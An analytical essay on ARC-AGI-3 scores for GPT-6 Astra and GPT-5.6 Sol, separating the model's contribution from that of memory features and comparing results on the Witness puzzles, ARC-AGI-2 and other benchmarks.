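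Chollet's original idea of general intelligence, which ARC Prize builds on, concerns problems that a system was neither designed nor trained to solve. Heavy practice on games that imitate ARC-AGI-3's would therefore weaken the case for Astra under ARC Prize's definition. It would hardly matter under OpenAI's definition, just as training in accounting doesn't count against an accountant.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* recounts that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September, and that Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester agrees that Huang's post sounded like marketing, but also criticises Marcus for shifting the debate from a definition of AGI he had helped to write to the ten tasks in his bet, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. The complaint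 is reasonable, because most people would fail a test that demanded superintelligence.

In December 2024, Chollet proposed a different standard, which is that AGI will have arrived when it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, Astra's score matters less than whether ARC Prize can still create such tasks. ARC Prize says it is looking into how to evaluate recursive self-improvement, where AI improves AI, and open-ended innovation, neither of which is easy for ordinary people. If it had to rely on these because it could no longer find easy tasks that defeat the models, Chollet's condition would be close to met, but it has not said that it has run out of easy tasks.

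## How much of the rise comes from the model and how much from memory between moves

OpenAI's headline score on ARC-AGI-3 went from 7.8% in July to 99.9% in September, but the model and its memory changed at the same time. Separating their effects requires scores for both Sol and Astra in each of ARC Prize's two setups, and ARC Prize has published only three of those four scores.

### How the Provider Adapter works

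The Provider Adapter combines retained reasoning with compaction, the two settings that OpenAI tried on Sol in July. With OpenAI's interface, a game goes roughly like this:

1. The harness sends the current screen. The model reasons privately and replies with an action.
2. OpenAI's system stores the private reasoning as part of the conversation and gives the response an ID.
3. The harness plays the action and sends the next screen together with that ID.
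4. The model now reads the conversation with its own earlier reasoning still in place, so it doesn't have to work out the same rules again.
5. When the conversation gets too long, compaction replaces the older part with a summary, and the game goes on from there.

The games and the scoring are the same in both setups. ARC Prize ran Astra in each and published both results on launch day, although OpenAI described the harness as its own in its launch footnote.

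TNW objected that the 99.9% score came from an assembled system, while OpenAI sells a model. But it acknowledged that any developer can call the features the adapter uses, and OpenAI uses them in ChatGPT and Codex. Most customers therefore use something closer to the adapter than to the Standard harness.

### Astra at six levels of effort

ARC Prize tested Astra on the Semi-Private set at every reasoning effort, once in each setup.

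| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

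The scores of 99.9% with the adapter and 62.7% without it are each the best of six runs. They come from different effort settings, as the news site EconoTimes (2026) pointed out, so the gap between them reflects both the adapter and the change in effort. At max effort, the model scores 98.6% with the adapter and 62.7% without it. The six runs with the adapter average 98.3%, so choosing the best one adds only 1.6 percentage points, less than a perfect score on one of the 55 games would contribute.

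The adapter also cost 34% to 60% less at every setting. On the 167 combinations of game and effort that Astra solved in both setups, ARC Prize found that the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times as fast, a 73% cut in time. Time fell more than token use, and language models read much faster than they write, so much of the saving probably came from Astra writing less because it no longer had to repeat its reasoning.

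Reasoning effort makes a large difference in the Standard harness, where Astra scores 45 points higher at max than at low, but little difference with the adapter, where the best and worst runs are 3.2 points apart. TNW noted that Astra with the adapter and no reasoning beat Astra at max effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. A plausible explanation is that a model with memory works out each rule once, after which most moves are routine. Without memory, it would have to work out the rule again on every move, and more reasoning would make it more likely to succeed.

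### Why no reasoning beat a little reasoning

The Standard scores climb steadily from low to max effort, but with reasoning set to none, Astra scored 35.2%, twice its score at low effort. That is also slightly above Opus 5's 30.2%, although a 5-point difference is well within the noise.

My best guess would be a dull one if the scores were closer together, namely luck.

The worst-case noise in the two runs combines to about 8 points, and the gap is 17.7 points. Chance could produce a gap that large, especially with twelve runs to look through, but not often.

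A likelier explanation is that with effort set to none, Astra had to reason in its visible replies, which the Standard harness keeps between moves. At low effort, the model does some brief reasoning in private, and the harness doesn't keep it. Astra may therefore have had more of its earlier reasoning available at none than at low. This is an inference, and ARC Prize has not offered an explanation.

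If low effort does badly only because the harness discards the reasoning, it should score higher than no effort once the reasoning is retained. The adapter scores fit this explanation, at 98.0% for low effort and 96.7% for none, though a difference that small could also be luck.

The costs are harder to interpret because they also depend on how far the model gets in the games. The run with effort set to none was the most expensive of the twelve, which long visible replies would help explain. But a model stuck on an early level soon hits the limit of five times the human baseline and stops, so a model that gets further costs more to run. That may be why the run at low effort cost less than the one at medium. A better check would be to measure the length of Astra's visible replies at each setting in the replays of the Public games. If the replies at none are not longer than those at low, the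 explanation is wrong.

The same row suggests that compaction matters more than retained reasoning, the adapter's other feature. With reasoning set to none, there should be little or no private reasoning to retain, yet the adapter still raised Astra's score from 35.2% to 96.7%. In the Standard harness, a note disappears after about 40 screens unless the model copies it out again, but with compaction its content can survive in the summary.

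This assumes that the model does no reasoning at the "none" setting, even while writing the summary, and that the setups don't differ in any other important way. Retained reasoning could matter more at the higher settings, where a model thinks privately and may write fewer notes.

### The missing score for Sol

With every run at max effort on the Semi-Private set, the comparison looks like this:

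| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | no published score |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Changing the model while keeping the Standard harness adds 54.9 points. Giving Astra the adapter then adds another 35.9, for a total of 90.8. By this calculation, the model accounts for 60% of the rise and memory for 40%.

The split could come out differently if Sol got the adapter first and Astra replaced it afterwards. Working that out requires the missing score. ARC Prize still listed 7.78% for GPT-5.6 on 20 November. (The list also has 96.37% for GPT-6.1 Sol, but that is a later model with a similar name.)

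Call Sol's missing score *x*. With the adapter first, memory adds *x* − 7.8 points and the model adds 98.6 − *x*. Neither order is more correct than the other, so a common solution is to average them, which game theorists call the Shapley value. The model's average contribution is

M = [54.9 + (98.6 − x)] / 2

and dividing M by 90.8 gives its share of the total.

| Assumed score for Sol with the adapter | Basis | Points from memory, if it comes first | Points from the model, if it comes second | Model's average share |
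|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | Sol's Public result, converted by ratio | 14.2 | 76.6 | 72% |
| 30% | OpenAI's rough estimate | 22.2 | 68.6 | 68% |
| 33% | Sol's Public result, converted by points | 25.2 | 65.6 | 66% |
| 62.7% | Same as Astra in the Standard harness | 54.9 | 35.9 | 50% |
| 90% | Hypothetical | 82.2 | 8.6 | 35% |

The model probably accounts for about two-thirds of the rise, since all three estimates for Sol are around half of Astra's 62.7% or less. The model's share is more than half if Astra scores higher with poor memory than Sol does with good memory. Memory's share would be more than half only if two settings raised Sol's score by over 55 points, and they raised it by 25 on the Public set in OpenAI's test.

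The hypothetical 90% is included because "memory" can be defined more broadly. Zeng and colleagues got Sol to 95.35% on the Public set with Schema. Someone who counted everything in Schema as memory would attribute much less of the rise to the model, but Schema does much more than help a model remember, because it also lets the model write and search a simulator of the game.

The 100% maximum also distorts the split between model and memory. Astra could gain at most 37.3 points from the adapter, so a harder set of games might have shown a larger effect. The maximum can also hide differences between models. If Sol did score 90% with the adapter, Astra could lead it by at most 10 points.

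Switching to log-odds doesn't solve this. Astra's scores of 98.6% and 99.9% differ by less than one game, but on that scale they are 2.7 apart, almost as much as the 3.0 between Sol and Astra in the Standard harness.

### Later models in both setups

Three later models also have scores from both setups. Faisal gives the Standard scores, and the adapter scores are from his article and ARC Prize's list. The list's score for Claude Fable 5.2 is presumably an adapter score too.

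| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gain | Share of the shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 | over 99% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 | 88% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 | 100% |

The last column is the best evidence that lack of memory was not the only thing limiting Sol's score. On the Public set, retained reasoning and compaction raised Sol from 13.3% to 38.3%, which removed 29% of its shortfall. The adapter removed at least 88% for each of these four models. The game sets differ, but hardly by enough to explain that gap. With memory between moves, Astra solved almost everything, while Sol still failed most of the time.

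The ranking also changes with the setup. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 10.9 points in the Standard harness but trails it by 2.3 points with the adapter. Neither lead is very secure, since the worst-case noise is about 8 points for the first comparison and the second lead amounts to little more than one game.

The comparison is clearer between Gemini 4 Argon and Fable 5.2, which score almost the same with the adapter but 31 points apart in the Standard harness, far more than chance can explain. Both adapter scores are too close to the maximum to show which model learns faster. Gemini's does show that it can learn nearly all of these games, which was not apparent from its 49.8% in the Standard harness.

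Faisal writes that the software around an agent can change its score as much as the model does. That is true within this group, where the adapter adds 16.5 to 47.7 points and the best and worst Standard scores differ by 31.4 points, but probably not for the rise from Sol to Astra.

An adapter score also partly reflects the provider's context management. ARC Prize describes the setup as using the features that each provider designed for its model, so one model may outscore another simply because its provider has better compaction. With models this close to 100%, a difference of one or two games would be enough to change their ranking.

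### What the Standard harness measures

ARC Prize says the Standard harness gives a model all the information it needs to solve each game and lets it decide what to keep in its notes. A model that loses its reasoning can rely on good notes or work the rules out again from the 40 or so screens it still sees. Working the rules out again is closer to what most people would call learning, but the Standard score doesn't separate it from skill at note-taking.

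At low effort, Astra scored 17.5% in the Standard harness and 98.0% with the adapter on the same games, so a model with a Standard score in the teens may still be able to learn nearly every game. Sol's 7.8% is therefore weak evidence of what Sol could learn, and the case that Sol was really weaker depends mostly on its 38.3% with retained reasoning.

Some of the 54.9-point gap between Sol and Astra may come from better notes. In June, ARC Prize reworded its prompt to encourage models to leave themselves notes.

 

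Sol and Astra both played with the same wording about notes, so it gave neither an advantage. But if a sentence about notes can affect the result, the harness partly tests whether a model works out that it should take them.

Good notes are still evidence of understanding, because the model has to choose which observations about a game matter. Long jobs also eventually outgrow any model's input, and compaction depends on a good summary. The Standard harness is unusual because the model has to pass on what it has learned through notes after every move. OpenAI neither trains nor deploys its models that way, so the harness tests a useful skill under conditions that few users will meet.

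### Runs that would settle the question

The most obvious missing result is Sol's score on the Semi-Private set with the adapter at max effort. A score near 30% would confirm that the model accounts for about two-thirds of the rise, and a score above 62.7% would show that memory accounts for the larger part.

The Sol run would be fairly cheap. Astra's run at max effort cost $17,332, and Astra's prices are two and a half times Sol's, according to TNW, so the same number of tokens would cost about $7,000 with Sol. Sol would probably get stuck more often and use more tokens, but its run would still cost far less than the roughly $359,000 that Astra's twelve runs cost at retail prices.

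Testing Opus 5 with the adapter might be even more informative. ARC Prize has tested it only in the Standard harness, where it scored 30.2%. That is close to Astra's score with reasoning set to none, which the adapter raised to 96.7%. If Opus 5 improved by a similar amount, a model from July could already have learned almost all of the games, and much of Astra's apparent lead would come from memory. If Opus 5 reached only 50% or 60%, the case for a real advance between July and September would be much stronger.

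Running Sol in the Standard harness with private reasoning set to none would test whether thinking in the visible reply substitutes for memory, the proposed explanation for Astra's odd result. If it does, Sol might score higher than the 7.8% it got at max reasoning. Running Astra with retained reasoning but no compaction, and then with compaction alone, would show which feature raises its score more.

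To separate note-taking from learning, ARC Prize could stop Astra halfway through a game in the Standard harness and let Sol continue from Astra's notes, then do the reverse. If Sol played well, its main weakness would be in working out the rules or writing them down. If it still got stuck, it would be worse than Astra at using a correct theory.

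## Whether the gain appears on other unfamiliar tasks

If Astra has become generally better at learning unfamiliar things, it should also do much better than earlier models on games that ARC Prize was not involved in making. If it mostly practised one genre, its lead should shrink on tests less like that genre. And if the Standard harness understated what earlier models could do, their scores should be closer to Astra's on tests where the software gives them more help.

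On the tests that compare the two models directly, Astra usually beats GPT-5.6 Sol, but never by anything close to its margin on ARC-AGI-3.

### Path puzzles with unstated rules

The most relevant of these tests is Guanghan Ning's private benchmark. *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes its 17 grid puzzles, which are inspired by the 2016 video game *The Witness*. The player draws a path from a start cell to a goal cell and submits it. The game accepts the path only if it obeys rules that the player doesn't know. Otherwise, it highlights the cells where the path broke a rule.

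Each game has 20 levels. The first five introduce the rules on small boards, and the later ones mostly involve planning a valid path on a larger board. The main score covers only the first five. Witness uses ARC Prize's action-efficiency formula, but its human baseline comes from members of Ning's team who hadn't seen the rules, not from the general public.

The harness gives models more help than ARC Prize's does. It draws the board in text with a legend and keeps a list of up to 15 rules that the model has written down. It doesn't let the model run code.

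The Decoder reported the first results in July. Claude Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable 5, and its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning suspected genre-specific training because of this pattern, though Witness results can't show what data Anthropic used.

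Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results didn't rule out a broad gain in reasoning. He argued that a puzzle with familiar mechanics may not test novelty at all, and that the poor result on the unusual game could be an isolated regression. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. He is right that one game can't settle the question. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness more broadly, though by far less than on ARC-AGI-3, so the two men disagree less than it first seemed.

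### Astra's result on Witness

The September paper adds Astra and Sol. It gives Opus 5 a score of 30.6, down from 43.4 earlier, presumably because the games or the setup had changed, so only the newer scores should be compared.

| Model | Score, first 5 levels | Score, all 20 levels | Levels solved (of 1,700) | Games finished (of 85 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.4 | 8.3 | 414 | 2 |
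| Claude Opus 5 | 30.6 | 9.4 | 405 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.6 | 11.3 | 389 | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 24.6 | 3.1 | 249 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.0 | 3.4 | 262 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.8 | 1.8 | 203 | 0 |

Over the first five levels, Astra beat Sol by 4.6 points. Each score averages five repeats of all 17 games, and the repeats vary too little for luck to explain the difference easily. But Astra's score is only 1.2 times Sol's, compared with 8.1 times on ARC-AGI-3. Astra also scored slightly below Opus 5, even though Opus 5 was limited to 16,000 reasoning tokens per request and Astra ran at max effort. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra had scored twice as high as Opus 5.

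Over all 20 levels, Astra has the highest score in the table, 3.3 times Sol's, but most of that lead may come from very few games. Astra finished 10 of its 85 runs, and its score hardly changed between repeats, so it probably finished the same two games all five times. Two perfect games out of 17 would give a score of 11.8, about what Astra got.

Ning and colleagues also tested how models perform when they are given the rules. They used the first five levels of eight public games, with private reasoning switched off, and added a card to the prompt that stated each game's rules. Astra's score rose from 63.7 to 98.6, and it cleared those levels in all 40 runs. A text of the same length with general advice but no rules raised Astra's score by only 5.1 points. With the rules card, Opus 5 improved by a similar amount, from 59.9 to 97.8.

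Astra can therefore apply the rules of these games almost perfectly, but often fails to find them. This fits poorly with ARC Prize's account, in which Astra became much better at finding the rules of a new environment.

Another result fits ARC Prize's account better. Without the caps in the scoring formula, Astra's score on the first five levels of the private games would be 182.7 instead of 27.6. Astra must have solved some levels in far fewer actions than the human testers needed, while failing many others completely. Kamradt saw the same all-or-nothing pattern on ARC-AGI-3.

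The Witness harness may also have lowered Astra's score. Each request includes the current board, the model's last few actions, its two latest attempts and its list of rules, but seems to leave out its earlier private reasoning. On ARC-AGI-3, keeping that reasoning and summarising old messages raised Astra's score by 36 points at max effort, so its 27.6 on Witness may well understate what it can do. But the other models played Witness under the same conditions, so the harness explains Astra's low score better than it explains its small lead.

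### Reading the board

Some of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 may come from a more mundane skill, reading the raw grid. When Ning and colleagues replaced the text drawing with the raw 64-by-64 grid, Opus 5's score barely moved, but Opus 4.8 lost half of its score. They also tried a minimal harness, similar to ARC Prize's, which removed the memory and other support as well.

| Setup | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Ratio |
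|---|---|---|---|
| Witness, text drawing and rule list | 22.8 | 30.6 | 1.3 |
| Witness, raw grid and rule list | 11.0 | 30.3 | 2.8 |
| Witness, minimal harness | 3.3 | 11.3 | 3.4 |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 1.5% | 30.2% | 20 |

The first three rows compare the same two models on the same games. The ratio more than doubles when the models have to work out for themselves which cells form an object, and removing the remaining support adds comparatively little. ARC Prize's Standard harness presents every screen as 4,096 numbers, so a model that reads such grids poorly will fail there before its ability to infer rules is tested.

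This helps explain why Opus 5 gained so much on ARC-AGI-3 and so little on Witness, but only partly, since a ratio of 20 is still far from 3.4. It is unknown whether the same applies to the step from Sol to Astra, because Ning and colleagues tried these setups only on Anthropic's two models, Kimi K3 and a small Qwen model.

### Practice that carries over

In the same paper, Ning and colleagues tested how far practice with such games transfers. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on 22 public Witness games. The model earned a point for each level it solved and lost a little for every request it used.

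Its score rose from 2.1 to 5.4 on the private games, whose rules were absent from the training games. It also improved by an average of 4.1 points on four tests of a different kind, including one that involved decoding invented ciphers. A smaller model with 9 billion parameters learned nothing from the same training.

Even if OpenAI had trained Astra on imitations of ARC-AGI-3, some of the benefit should appear on other tasks, with the largest gains on those most like the training games. Astra's results roughly fit this pattern. They would also fit a moderate general advance that ARC-AGI-3 exaggerated, because the benchmark's scoring can turn a somewhat lower chance of getting stuck into a much higher score. We can't distinguish between these two explanations using Witness.

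### Sol and Astra on broader tests

The table below compares Sol and Astra on several tests, using the same rough log-odds scale as before.

| Test | Sol | Astra | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% | 3.0 |
| Witness, all 20 levels | 3.4 | 11.3 | 1.3 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 0.4 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.6% | 0.3 |
| Witness, first 5 levels | 23.0 | 27.6 | 0.2 |
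| SlopCode Bench, strict solve rate | 14.3% | 16.3% | 0.2 |

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can operate a computer. As in ARC-AGI-3, the model has to look at a screen, act and check the result. But OSWorld 2.0 is a weak test of how models handle unfamiliar tasks, because their training data includes a great deal about ordinary software and they can predict what most buttons do before pressing them.

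Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* tests whether code stays correct and clean as an AI agent works on it. Astra leads by four of the 196 checkpoints on the strict measure, while Sol is slightly ahead on two looser ones. Programming is one of the tasks AI models are trained on most, so the benchmark is at best a test of general strength rather than of performance on unfamiliar tasks.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis found no overall gain. Its Intelligence Index combines many tests into one number, and at launch Astra scored 61, the same as Sol. TNW reports that Astra improved on some of the tests and got worse on others. Its hallucination rate on a knowledge test fell from 92% to 51%, and it did better at long office-type tasks. Despite its large gain on unfamiliar games, it did worse on some familiar work, namely banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts.

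The research group Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Astra set a record of 169 that stood until November. The two indices use different tests, so their results can differ. Neither measures performance on unfamiliar tasks separately, and an average over mostly familiar tasks could stay the same even if Astra had become much better at learning new things.

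According to Faisal, ARC Prize's account of the year says two mathematical proofs draw on the capabilities behind ARC-AGI-3 performance. One is OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, and the other is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. The proofs were certainly new, and they are stronger evidence of broad ability in 2026's AI systems than any puzzle score. But they provide no comparison between Astra and Sol, and mathematics, like the games, offers exact feedback.

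### Other games, and robots

Astra does far worse when a game keeps running while it thinks. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites a test by Aggarwal and Welleck that uses 100 generated minigames at their highest difficulty. Astra passed 75.0% of them when the game paused for it to think, but only 9.0% in real time. ARC-AGI-3 always pauses while the model thinks, so its scores don't measure this weakness. The 75.0% suggests that Astra can handle a wide range of small games, but it isn't evidence of a gain without a score for Sol to compare it with.

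Robot benchmarks show a similar dependence on favourable conditions. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Astra succeeds more often when it can consult the benchmark's recorded demonstrations and when it gets extra steps in which failures are not penalised. A real robot facing a new task would not automatically have either. ARC-AGI-3 is a harder test of learning from scratch because it offers no demonstrations, although mistakes have little consequence there too.

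Some of the evidence from games is anecdotal. In *My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, James reports that Opus 5 solved a ten-room text adventure in which the player needs three keys and has to understand a rotating room. He wrote the game himself and it contains no grids, so this is a small sign that progress before Astra reached beyond ARC-AGI-3's format. Astra finished the video game Portal, but tbreak points out that so many people have documented its rooms and solutions that finishing it shows little about unfamiliar games.

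### Why ARC-AGI-2 can't confirm the gain

ARC-AGI-2, from the same organisation, also tests models on puzzles that are new to them, but the strongest models now score so close together on it that it is little help in comparing them.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% |
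| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Grok 4.7 | 61.4% | 10.05% |

The ARC-AGI-2 scores come from ARC Prize's results list. So do the ARC-AGI-3 scores for DeepSeek and Grok, which are listed without a harness. The other ARC-AGI-3 scores are from the Standard harness.

The top six models are within 5.4 points of one another on ARC-AGI-2 but spread over 73 points on ARC-AGI-3. The order also changes. Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-2's static puzzles but gets only about a quarter of Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3's games. DeepSeek's model leads Grok 4.7 by almost 17 points on ARC-AGI-2 and trails it on ARC-AGI-3.

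ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the difference as one between passive fluid intelligence and adapting on the fly. A static puzzle provides all the evidence at the start, whereas in a game the model has to decide which evidence to collect, remember it and work out what counts as winning. DeepSeek's scores suggest that a model can have the first ability without the second, but practice on the older format could also explain the gap, as it could for Inkling 2 Small.

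For Astra, the comparison is simply uninformative. Sol had only 7.5 points left to gain on ARC-AGI-2, and Astra gained 2.5 of them.

### A small model with a Python session

Tufa Labs used an open-source system that can run offline to score its 72.56% on the fully private games, in a contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions.

ARC Prize described the team's system, called The Duck, after it won an interim prize in June. The final version may differ. In June it ran Qwen 3.6 27B, a small open model, and treated each game as a programming problem:

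1. The system stores the state of the game in Python variables.
2. The model looks at the board as a picture, as a text grid or through a tool that zooms in on regions, whichever suits the situation.
3. It reasons, then writes and runs code to examine the board or try out an idea.
4. It takes an action, sees the result and starts again.
5. When the record gets too long, the system deletes the oldest messages and keeps the instructions and recent history.

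The team found that the model played worse with hand-made tools than when it improvised, and credited its gains to better base models and to using images. The runner-up in June, Reki, built more knowledge of the format into its program, which preferred to click on small, rare-coloured shapes that look like buttons and stopped clicking on types of object that had never reacted. A third entrant noticed that results on the Public games poorly predicted results on the hidden ones, so tuning a system to the known games evidently wasn't enough to do well on the others.

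A score above 62.7% therefore doesn't require Astra's general ability, because code can do much of the problem-solving. On Witness, Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model of the same size as the one in The Duck, scored 6.4 in the ordinary harness and 26.6 in Prime-Agent, which lets it run programs. When Ning and colleagues found the first level on which code had produced the winning moves and gave no credit for that level or any later one, the score fell to 5.9. In a separate test, telling the model the rules raised its score by only about 2 points. A model of this size apparently struggles to plan a solution even when it knows the rules, and a search program can do that planning for it.

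Astra had no code in the Standard harness and had to do its planning itself. This makes its 62.7% more impressive than a similar score from Kaggle, but that judgment rests on the test conditions rather than the score. How a score was obtained also matters on older ARC benchmarks. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), reached 13.33% on that benchmark's public puzzles without a neural network.

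### Tests that could decide the matter

The cheapest useful experiment would be to run Sol and Astra on Witness with the raw grid and again with the minimal harness. If Astra's lead grew well beyond 1.2 times, its ability to read the board and cope without memory would explain a good part of its lead on ARC-AGI-3. If the lead stayed small, that would strengthen the suspicion that Astra is unusually good at ARC Prize's own kind of game.

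Tasks without a grid would test breadth better. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) has 20 text-based game templates with hidden rules, some of which deliberately contradict an experienced player's expectations. In one, the player must learn from feedback which actions lead to a promotion at work, and knowledge of real workplaces can mislead. An agent plays each game for five or ten episodes, and the layout, characters or details of the rules vary between instances. Habits from grid puzzles would help little here, and the change in score from the first episode to the last would measure learning more directly than a single run does.

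Comparing games that differ in only one respect would also help. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* recommends changing a game's appearance, controls or rules separately, so that researchers can attribute a gain to one of them. ARC Prize could do this with its existing games, for example by presenting a hidden game as text with its rules unchanged. If Astra kept its lead over Sol in the text version, the lead would have to come from something other than reading grids.

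Any such test would have to stay private to remain useful. Epoch AI is more secretive than most about *Mystery Game Puzzles*, a set of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game that it refuses to name, so that companies can't prepare for it. But the model only has to choose the best next move, so a high score would be better evidence of planning than of exploration.

ARC Prize aims to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it targets the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. A large lead for Astra over Sol on ARC-AGI-4 would be strong evidence of a general advance, because neither model's developers could have practised the format before September 2026. A low score for both would be harder to interpret, because Astra could have become much better at learning the rules of a game somebody else designed without becoming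 better at inventing something.
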